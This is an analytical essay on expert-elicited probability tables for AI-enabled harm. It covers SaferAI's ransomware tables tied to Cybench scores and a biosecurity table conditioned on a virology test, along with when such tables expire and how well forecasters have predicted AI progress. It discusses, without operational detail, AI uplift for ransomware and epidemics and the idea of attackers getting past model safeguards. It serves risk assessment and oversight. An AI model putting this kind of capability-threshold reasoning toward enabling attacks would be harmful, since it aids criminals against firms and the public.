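# Expiry dates and re-elicitation triggers for expert AI harm probabilities

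## What a harm table is and how it goes out of date

A harm table is a set of expert answers to one question, asked at several levels of AI capability. The question might be how likely a criminal attack would be to succeed if the attackers had an AI system at a given level. Each level has its own row, which holds the experts' estimates, either as probabilities or as amounts such as dollars of damage per year. A regulator or an AI company can find the row that matches the system it is worried about and read off a number.

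Experts estimate the probabilities in a harm table because hardly anyone has statistics on harm from AI. Such tables exist for cyberattacks and for biological risk, where one set of forecasts is conditional on how well AI does on a virology test. AI systems, the tests that rank them and the defences against misuse keep changing after the experts give their estimates, so anyone who relies on a table needs a way to tell when it is out of date.

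### What goes into a table

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts. The organisers fix the wording of the question, decide beforehand how to combine the estimates, and collect one from each expert separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants.

For a harm table, each expert gives a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing supposing that another is true. For example, an expert might say that a particular gang has a 45% chance of writing working malware if it has a model that can find memory flaws in programs. The expert doesn't have to guess whether or when such a model will exist, which is the method's appeal in a fast-moving field. When a better model comes out, users of the table move down a row. One could instead show experts a finished model and ask what damage it will do. They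 would have more to go on, but their answer would go out of date when that model was replaced.

The condition must be checkable, so the rows are usually based on scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a system can get on it, which is nominally 100% but lower in practice if some of the tasks are faulty. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them.

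Percentage-point gains are a poor measure of improvement when scores are close to 100%. A model that goes from 50% to 55% still fails nearly as often as before, while one that goes from 94% to 99% has cut its failures from six in a hundred to one. Log-odds correct for this. For a score or probability p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). On that scale, 50% is 0, the step from 50% to 55% is about 0.2, and the step from 94% to 99% is about 1.8. A score of 100% has no finite log-odds, which is appropriate because a perfect score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability.

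### How SaferAI built its cyberattack tables

The research organisation SaferAI made a small table first, in a two-hour online workshop. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, took a single step of an attack on a large company, the making of the malware, and asked how likely a criminal group was to manage it. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The workshop's experts then looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking contests, each with a record of how long the fastest human team needed. For each puzzle they supposed that it was the hardest one a model could solve and gave a new probability, once alone and once more after a discussion in one of two groups. These are the final answers for the four easier puzzles (each range rests on two to four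 people):

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

The estimates were 30 to 35% for the models available at the time and 40 to 65% for a model that saturated Cybench. Most of the gap between the groups came from one disagreement. Group A thought that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model able to solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than contest puzzles, so solving the puzzles was weak evidence that a model could help with it.

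Nine months later, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to nine whole attacks, using the procedure described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Human experts worked on one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a fairly small firm.

SaferAI starts with a scenario narrow enough to estimate. About ten criminals with roughly $1 million in funding break into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, copy its data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. SaferAI then splits the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting in, running their code, gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network. The attackers have to succeed at every step, so the chance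 that the whole attack succeeds is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before.

SaferAI next estimated a baseline without AI, giving the criminals a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running their code, 70% of gaining administrator rights and 65% of spreading. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the remaining steps gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year and costing the victim about $0.8 million per success, would cause roughly $102 million in losses a year. Some of these inputs have little evidence behind them. To reach the ten groups, SaferAI started from about 700 ransomware crews and guessed in turn how many are ten-person teams, how many of those attack firms of this size, how many both steal and encrypt data, and how many break in through a software flaw. The plausible range was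 1 to 40 groups.

The rows came from two benchmarks that models had not yet saturated: Cybench, whose tasks are ranked by the fastest human time, and BountyBench, a collection of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. BountyBench has no reliable difficulty ranking, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and merged the lists. Each quantity in the model is estimated from one of the two benchmarks, and the fit is sometimes poor. For instance, the model estimates the success of ransom negotiations from Cybench, on the argument that cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the criminals can encrypt.

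For each of five tasks per benchmark, the experts estimated the value of a quantity, assuming that the attackers had the model and that this was the hardest task it could solve. This meant that the model succeeded at the task more than nine times out of ten, could also do the easier ones, and mostly failed at anything harder. Murray and colleagues also encouraged the experts to consider what else a model that good could probably do.

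The experts answered in two rounds under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). In the first round, each expert worked alone and gave four figures per question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then met online, where superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) questioned their reasoning. Afterwards they estimated again, alone, and did not have to agree. To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws values for the whole attack from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times keeps the experts' disagreement visible in the result.

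Eliciting these estimates takes a lot of work. Each expert gives fifty sets of figures per round, one for each of ten quantities at five levels. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine accepted. The one scenario they worked on cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate the experts.

A model's result rarely matches a row exactly. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues drew a curve through the experts' answers, so a model whose hardest solved puzzle took humans three hours gets a value between the 123-minute and 244-minute rows. The ransomware study rounded down instead. In autumn 2025, the best Cybench result that SaferAI used, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, corresponded to solving puzzles that take humans up to about 45 minutes. The nearest lower row that human experts had filled in was for an 11-minute puzzle, so that became the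 "current AI" row.

The experts grew less sure as the tasks got harder. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, their answers spread further apart with each level. For probabilities, the spread stayed about the same, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the total for annual damage, very large losses took up a growing share of the range, especially in the saturated row, which describes a model that can complete every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues find this unsurprising because nobody had yet observed such a model, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

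### Four ways a table ages

As models improve, users move down the table's rows, but the table can fail before the rows run out, and how anyone would notice depends on the cause. One protection is a maximum age, after which nobody may use the table until a review has checked whether it still holds. The other is a trigger, an event defined in advance that forces the review earlier.

#### The score moves into guesswork

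The human experts filled in five Cybench rows, for the 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th puzzles out of 42 in order of difficulty. The best model of the time reached about the 20th, so two rows described AI that existed and three described AI that the experts had to imagine. As models improve, users start taking their figures from those three rows. The table hasn't changed, but the figures in use are now forecasts by people who had never seen such a system. The table has no rows after the 38th puzzle, so every model stronger than that gets the same figure.

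A fixed expiry date is a weak safeguard here, because scores jump when a developer releases a model. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of a slightly smaller set in autumn 2025. That is a gain of about 2.1 in log-odds, and a second gain of that size would bring the score to about 91%. A trigger tied to the score itself works better, provided that somebody checks the right source. When Murray and colleagues checked, the top result on the public Cybench leaderboard was still 22.5%, and they found the newer score in the developer's own documentation.

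#### The same score comes to mean something else

One expert in the pilot gave a probability of only 33% for a model that could solve the four-hour puzzle, citing the fact that building tools around a language model is still hard. Once such tools are available ready-made, a gang can do more with a model that has the same score. Better tools can also raise the score of an unchanged model. When Cybench's creators tested eight models without guidance, most solved some puzzles of up to 11 minutes but none that were longer. US and UK government testers put their own software around five models, including three from the earlier test, and each reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 puzzles of up to 32 minutes.

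A given benchmark score can also come to imply less than it once did. If a developer trains a model on the benchmark's own tasks, the model's score rises, but its ability to attack a company may not. In the ransomware workshop, some participants argued that older models tended to be good at everything or at nothing, so one that coded well also negotiated well. They said newer training methods had weakened that link, so a high hacking score implied less about a model's skill at negotiating ransoms than it had before.

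The score trigger doesn't catch any of this, because the score can stay the same while its meaning changes, or rise for the wrong reason. A yearly review would find the problem only if the reviewers looked for it. The events to watch for are a widely available new tool for running models as agents, evidence that test answers have leaked into training data, and a marked change in how developers train their models.

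#### The world behind the table changes

SaferAI's tables hold defences constant while the attackers' AI gets better. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, which is plausible for a while but less so each year. The tables also assume that criminals can get round any safeguards a developer puts on its models.

The baseline changes even without AI. In surveys by the security firm Sophos, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. The ransomware group Cl0p was once known for encrypting data as well as stealing it, but now it mostly just steals it, which takes it out of the scenario. Much of the data behind the baseline was already two or three years old when the baseline was set. Murray and colleagues expect such models to need constant updating, and some to need replacing.

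A fixed expiry date works well for slow drift of this sort, and SaferAI's assumptions come close to implying one of a year. The low and high figures for recovery costs allow for price changes "over the coming year", and Murray and colleagues justify leaving out wholly new kinds of attack by looking only twelve months ahead. After a year, part of that reasoning no longer applies, regardless of how AI models have changed. Sudden breaks still need a re-elicitation trigger. For example, after police disrupted LockBit, then a leading ransomware operation, in February 2024, the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68.

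#### New evidence would change the answers

A harm table can go out of date because people learn more, even if the world hasn't changed. The two groups in the pilot were more than 20 points apart on the four-hour puzzle because they disagreed about whether contest puzzles are good evidence about real malware work. An uplift study, which compares how people do at a task with and without AI, could settle much of that disagreement. Whatever it found, some of the experts would have to change their estimates by a lot.

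New evidence can make a harm table out of date before it is published. SaferAI ran its last simulations in October 2025 and published in December. Between those dates, Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The nine experts could not have read that account before answering, and we don't know whether it would have changed their answers.

Murray and colleagues would also reopen the estimates if a table implied ten times the damage but yearly loss figures showed no effect. They admit that this comparison is hard to make cleanly, because AI capability and attack statistics change at the same time. Scheduled reviews suit evidence that accumulates slowly, such as annual loss figures, but a single striking study or incident should start a review when it appears.

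### What to write down on the day

A reviewer can't notice any of this later without knowing what the experts took for granted, and no one will remember that after a year.

The date that matters is the day the experts gave their final estimates. Publication may come months later, and the baseline data may be years older, so the record should include all three dates.

The table should also record the best models available at the time, their scores, and how the testers got those scores, including what software surrounded the model, how many attempts it had, and which tasks were left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench covered only 37 of the 42 puzzles, and SaferAI lowered it to 48% by counting the missing five as failures. The best BountyBench result allowed three attempts per task, although the experts were picturing a model that succeeds nine times out of ten. The table should include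 the rule for matching a score to a row as well, because otherwise a later user may choose a different row for the same result.

The ransomware study also specifies the assumed defences, which are those of a firm that does the basics of security reasonably well. In the pilot the organisers had not specified this, and the experts had to ask what level of defence to assume, how long the gang had, how good it was with language models, and whether "can solve" meant once or every time. Several answered on slightly different assumptions. Murray and colleagues threw out the answers of two people who had misread the question.

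The organisers should also mark in the table which rows rest on observation and what was observed. Even for the lower rows, SaferAI's experts had seen only that models of that strength existed, and nobody had measured how much those models helped a ransomware gang.

The last item to record is each expert's reasons. The pilot's published table prints the experts' individual figures next to any reasons they gave. The ransomware report summarises the discussion for each step of the attack, which is easier to read but does not show which argument each figure rests on. On gaining administrator rights, for example, some experts argued that AI would add little once the attackers were inside, unless it could find flaws that nobody knew about. If models start finding such flaws, a reviewer who has each expert's reasons will know which estimates to reopen and whom to ask.

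## How well experts have predicted AI progress

How long a harm table should stay in use depends partly on how fast AI will move through its rows. If AI takes five years to get from one row to the next, something else will probably invalidate the table first. If it takes six months, users will soon be relying on rows that are based on guesswork. The forecasting record also matters for the estimates themselves, because an expert who is behind on what AI can already do may picture a different system from the one a question describes.

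In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, set up a contest to forecast benchmark scores. Four other exercises are more useful now because they are more recent and one of them produced its own harm table.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They made and debated forecasts in four stages. The tournament rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

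By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
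| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasts were badly wrong, especially the superforecasters', but the four errors are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be. All four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so a forecaster who failed to anticipate it would have got all four wrong. The averages also leave out other indicators of AI progress that were among the resolved questions.

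The forecasters overestimated progress on renewable hydrogen and carbon removal, so a general habit of caution can't explain their errors on AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

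The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the experts did clearly better on the AI questions. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about it in years when optimistic forecasts were more accurate. Four closely related outcomes aren't enough to tell which.

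The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, including risk from AI, and found correlations close to zero. More accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates. The tournament results therefore don't support choosing people for a harm table by their record on short-run questions.

### A biological risk table and its virology condition

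In 2025 the same institute published something close to a harm table, and in doing so tested its experts' sense of timing. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen suppositions about what language models could do, and under others about safeguards. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert's answers included these:

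| Supposition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaking and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers checked whether existing models had already done so because the risk estimate rose so steeply if AI matched that team. OpenAI's o3 had already reached the threshold in April 2025. Someone who trusted the experts' dates would have kept using 0.3% for at least five more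 years, although the table's row for existing AI gave a figure five times as high.

The experts were wrong about when the condition would hold, but that does not mean their 1.5% estimate was wrong. Nobody will be able to check that estimate soon, because at 1.5% a year such an epidemic would take 67 years on average to occur.

A wrong forecast of when AI will reach a capability can still distort an estimate of the risk if it does. The experts were supposing that a model would pass the test in early 2026, years before most of them thought it likely. Some may have assumed that if this happened so early, AI must also have advanced faster than expected in every other way, and raised their risk estimates accordingly. If so, 1.5% is too high for a model that can match virologists on a test but is otherwise about as capable as people expected. The estimate could also be too low, if experts pictured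 a weaker assistant than o3 turned out to be. Experts don't always underrate AI in biology, though. In one laboratory trial, they overestimated how much it would help.

Scoring long-range forecasts early can show that a predicted date was too late, but not that it was too early. In 2025, for example, a forecast that a capability will arrive after 2030 can be proved wrong only if the capability has already arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute found one of its thirteen capabilities clearly present and another, good answers to long-form questions about biological threats, probably present. Experts may have dated some of the other eleven too early, but it will take years to find out.

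### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

The survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025 doesn't have that problem, since its organisers fixed the questions and closing date in advance and then published every result. AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through X and its own newsletter, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed their answers. About three-quarters of the forecasters said they had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If experts underestimate AI because they are sceptical of it, this group should not have underestimated it.

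The survey asked for the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where 1 is the level of a human expert, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result 1.13. The other four use percentages, so it is possible to compare the gain that forecasters expected with the gain that followed, both in log-odds. The last column of this table is new arithmetic on Epoch AI's figures and not a finding of the survey:

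| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

The median forecast was that the Cybench score would rise from 35% to 62%, a gain of 1.1 in log-odds. It rose to 82%, a gain of 2.1, nearly twice as much. The four ratios of actual to forecast gain have a geometric mean of about 1.2, which would mean that AI advanced roughly a fifth further during the year than the median forecaster expected.

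That figure isn't very reliable. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the organisers updated the starting scores several weeks in. The SWE-bench ratio falls to about 0.5 when measured from the updated starting score of 71.7%. The FrontierMath ratio stays at 1.0 even though the starting score rose from 2% to 24%, and the mean of the four ratios falls to about 1.1. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its scores at the start and end of the year aren't fully comparable.

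The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Before o3 came out, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. The published forecast of 40% combines forecasts from people who hadn't seen the o3 news with forecasts from people who slightly overreacted to it.

SWE-bench is the only one of the four where forecasters expected too much. Their median forecast was 88%, and Epoch AI puts the benchmark's saturation point at around 90%, so the score could fall well short of the forecast but could barely exceed it. It would therefore be unwise to treat this overestimate as cancelling out the miss on Cybench.

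#### Why forecasters missed Cybench

Cybench matters most here because SaferAI based its cyberattack tables on it. The best Cybench score SaferAI could find in autumn 2025 was 55%, and the survey's figure for the end of 2025 is 82%.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error in their explanations. Some only remarked that the benchmark looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought that AI companies would hold back high scores, since a model that excels at hacking contests invites scrutiny. Any error from that second belief is about what companies publish, so the forecasters may have understood the models' abilities better than their forecasts suggest. The error still counts against them for a harm table, because its users mostly have only published scores to go on.

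For SWE-bench, some forecasters reasoned that scores rise quickly once they are on the steep middle part of the curve, and that companies were training hard for that test. The point about the curve applied at least as well to Cybench, which stood at 35%, and was a better argument than the one they used there. But one cyber benchmark in one year doesn't establish that experts generally underestimate AI's progress in hacking. The same forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and OpenAI did.

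#### Scores were easier to predict than consequences

The survey's forecasts were worse for questions about things outside the laboratory. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August figure for OpenAI. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct baseline, a tripling, the fastest growth that many respondents had in mind, would have given only $19.2 billion.

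The median respondent put a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. But forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The ranges people gave show the same pattern. Respondents could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and each question received between 111 and 149 usable intervals. For RE-Bench, SWE-bench and OSWorld, about 86% to 87% of the intervals contained the result, slightly more than the intended 80%. The share was 76.5% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and only 57.7% for revenue.

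Forecasters did worse at predicting consequences in the world, like revenue or biological risk, than at predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. This is a problem for harm tables, because their experts also have to estimate consequences in the world and have even less good data to work from.

### Months ahead: METR's time horizon

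The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another Forecasting Research Institute project, surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked about the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model should complete four times out of five. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates the human time for each task, has the model try it several times, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 80%.

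The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the general public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, on 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

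Some of this surprise was about existing capabilities rather than future ones. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so the model had probably reached that level by the time many of the panel answered, though they didn't know it. People who fill in a harm table may also be unaware of the best system that exists.

The measurement is also rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. It found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) cautions that its curve has too few parameters to fit the 80% horizon separately from the 50% one, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% figure. Given this uncertainty, the gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours is not meaningful. The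 doubling since April is harder to attribute to measurement error, though it also rests on one model.

Historically, METR's 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, and METR reports a very similar trend at 80%. Extrapolating at that pace from 1.5 hours on 20 April to the end of the year, a little over eight months, gives about 3.4 hours, which matches the experts' median. Progress had recently been faster, however, and a doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours.

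The panel's longer forecast looks weaker. The median expert predicted that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and even at the old pace of doubling every seven months it would reach eight hours in early 2027. For it to grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen from months to two or three years. Such a slowdown is possible, but the trend showed no sign of one.

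Mythos Preview was still the latest entry in METR's log in August, and figures for later models are less reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which was estimated from models' scores on a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. That figure is probably too high, because it would require the horizon to have doubled about every five weeks since May. Naam also thinks such numbers mislead about real work. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI imply 80% horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes.

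In November 2026 METR released an extended test, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The old tasks had become too short, and METR had already warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remains exponential on some capabilities, but models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

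### Overshoots, and the case for extending the trend

A list of famous misses would make experts look worse than they are, because surprises get written up. For example, in late 2025 the same panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But those five years of expected progress amounted to only a few problems. A reader pointed out under the post that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that the four best earlier models had already solved three between them.

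People who expected very fast progress have also been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Commenters in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that it predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that August, when the best score was 75%, and that its fastest curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. In April 2026, the 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours.

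In 2026 the scenario's own team made the opposite error and underestimated progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than the team expected, and cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the amount by which AI was speeding up AI research "very unexpected". So an organiser can't correct for bias just by recruiting people who expect rapid change.

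In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule. This result covers all 38 questions, many of them about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where mechanical rules are hard to beat, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

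On METR's measure, AI has progressed faster than the long-run trend predicted. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model then stood at about five hours, and she had deliberately gone above the trend since 2019, which implied a little under 20. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure for December would be over 100 hours. She made that judgement with ten months of the year left, and the 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few long tasks left that were too hard for models.

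Extrapolating a trend requires choosing which data to use. By Greenblatt's figures, the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 in 2024 and every 135 in 2025, so a forecaster who used the whole history would have fallen further behind each year. Using only recent data captures such changes but relies on a handful of models. A doubling of the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly the same difficulty for AI, so a model's horizon can rise sharply through that range with little improvement in the model. Beyond half an hour, where the best models now are, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, which makes doublings a better measure of progress. The doubling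 rate is also more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, it changed by less than 10% regardless of the assumptions about how long tasks take humans.

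## Setting a maximum age for the table

A harm table doesn't forecast when anything will happen, so the fact that forecasters have often underestimated the speed of AI progress is not enough to justify giving the table a shorter life. If Cybench scores rose twice as fast as people expected, it doesn't directly follow that a table meant to last two years should last one.

### Why an early score doesn't make the table false

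The probabilities in a harm table are conditional on a score. A forecast of AI progress gives the probability that some model will have reached that score by a certain date. Anyone who wants the risk in a particular year needs both:

P(harm in year t) = Σ P(harm | best score is s) × P(best score is s in year t), summed over all scores s

The misses on Cybench and the virology test concern only the second factor. If a score arrives two years early, users move down the table two years early and read the figure already listed there. That figure is conditional on the score, so the score's early arrival doesn't refute it.

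SaferAI chose the conditional form partly for this reason. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that tying risk to benchmark scores makes a risk model "more future-proof". They preferred benchmarks to uplift studies and red-teaming (testers trying to draw harmful behaviour out of an AI model) because the results of those methods apply to one AI model and become outdated when the next one is released.

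The objection can be extended, because the figures in a table also depend on conditions outside its rows, such as how well firms defend themselves and how much ransom they pay. On this ground, a row deserves more trust if models reach its score three months after the elicitation rather than three years after, because those conditions have had less time to change.

A missed date is not in itself evidence that any figure in the table is wrong. There are still reasons to check a table sooner when AI progress speeds up, though some are stronger than others.

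### Reasons to check sooner anyway

#### Speculative rows come into use

SaferAI's ransomware table had three speculative Cybench rows for models that nobody had yet seen. By the end of December 2025, the best published score was 82%. If that score covers all 42 puzzles, it corresponds to about the 34th in order of difficulty, which is in the table's fourth row. If it covers only 37 puzzles, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's earlier score did, and the missing five count as failures, it corresponds to about the 30th puzzle, which rounds down to the third row. Either way, users were taking figures from the speculative part of the table within weeks of its publication.

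There is good reason to review the figures early, though they may still be right. People began to rely on them before anyone had checked them, just when experts could first do that by looking at a real model instead of an imagined one.

Readers can't always tell from the width of the estimates which rows are speculative. The human experts' range for total damage widened as the hypothetical model got stronger, but Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' uncertainty was similar at all capability levels and lowest for the AI available at the time.

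#### The benchmark runs out of room

A score that rises early also leaves less of the benchmark to climb, so the table stops responding to progress sooner.

A benchmark's age alone is a poor guide to how much longer it will be useful, and choosing a new one gives little protection against saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and counted one as saturated when its top five models scored so close together that measurement noise could account for most of the spread. By that measure, 29 of the 60 were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant, although age did help to predict saturation once they took other features into account.

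The number of tasks was the other consistent predictor, since a small test can't detect small differences. On Cybench's 40 tasks, by the usual formula for sampling error, a model has to beat one that scores 80% by about 14 points, or six tasks, before the gap is clearly more than luck. That leaves room for about one distinguishable step between 80% and a perfect score, though two models tested on the same tasks can be compared a little more finely. So the argument from lost range also holds, however good the experts' judgement was.

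#### The experts may have misjudged what a score means

The weakest argument for distrusting the figures themselves, though the most tempting, is that people who were wrong about how fast scores would rise may also be wrong about what a score implies.

The two judgements do not always go together. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who expects general AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. A crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmark scores reflect progress towards general AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at everything before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

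The direction of the error is also unknown. The survey's forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Experts who tie harm closely to test scores will overestimate it if models improve on tests faster than they become useful, but will underestimate it if criminals find uses that no expert thought of. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply every figure in a table by a correction for experts expecting AI to progress too slowly.

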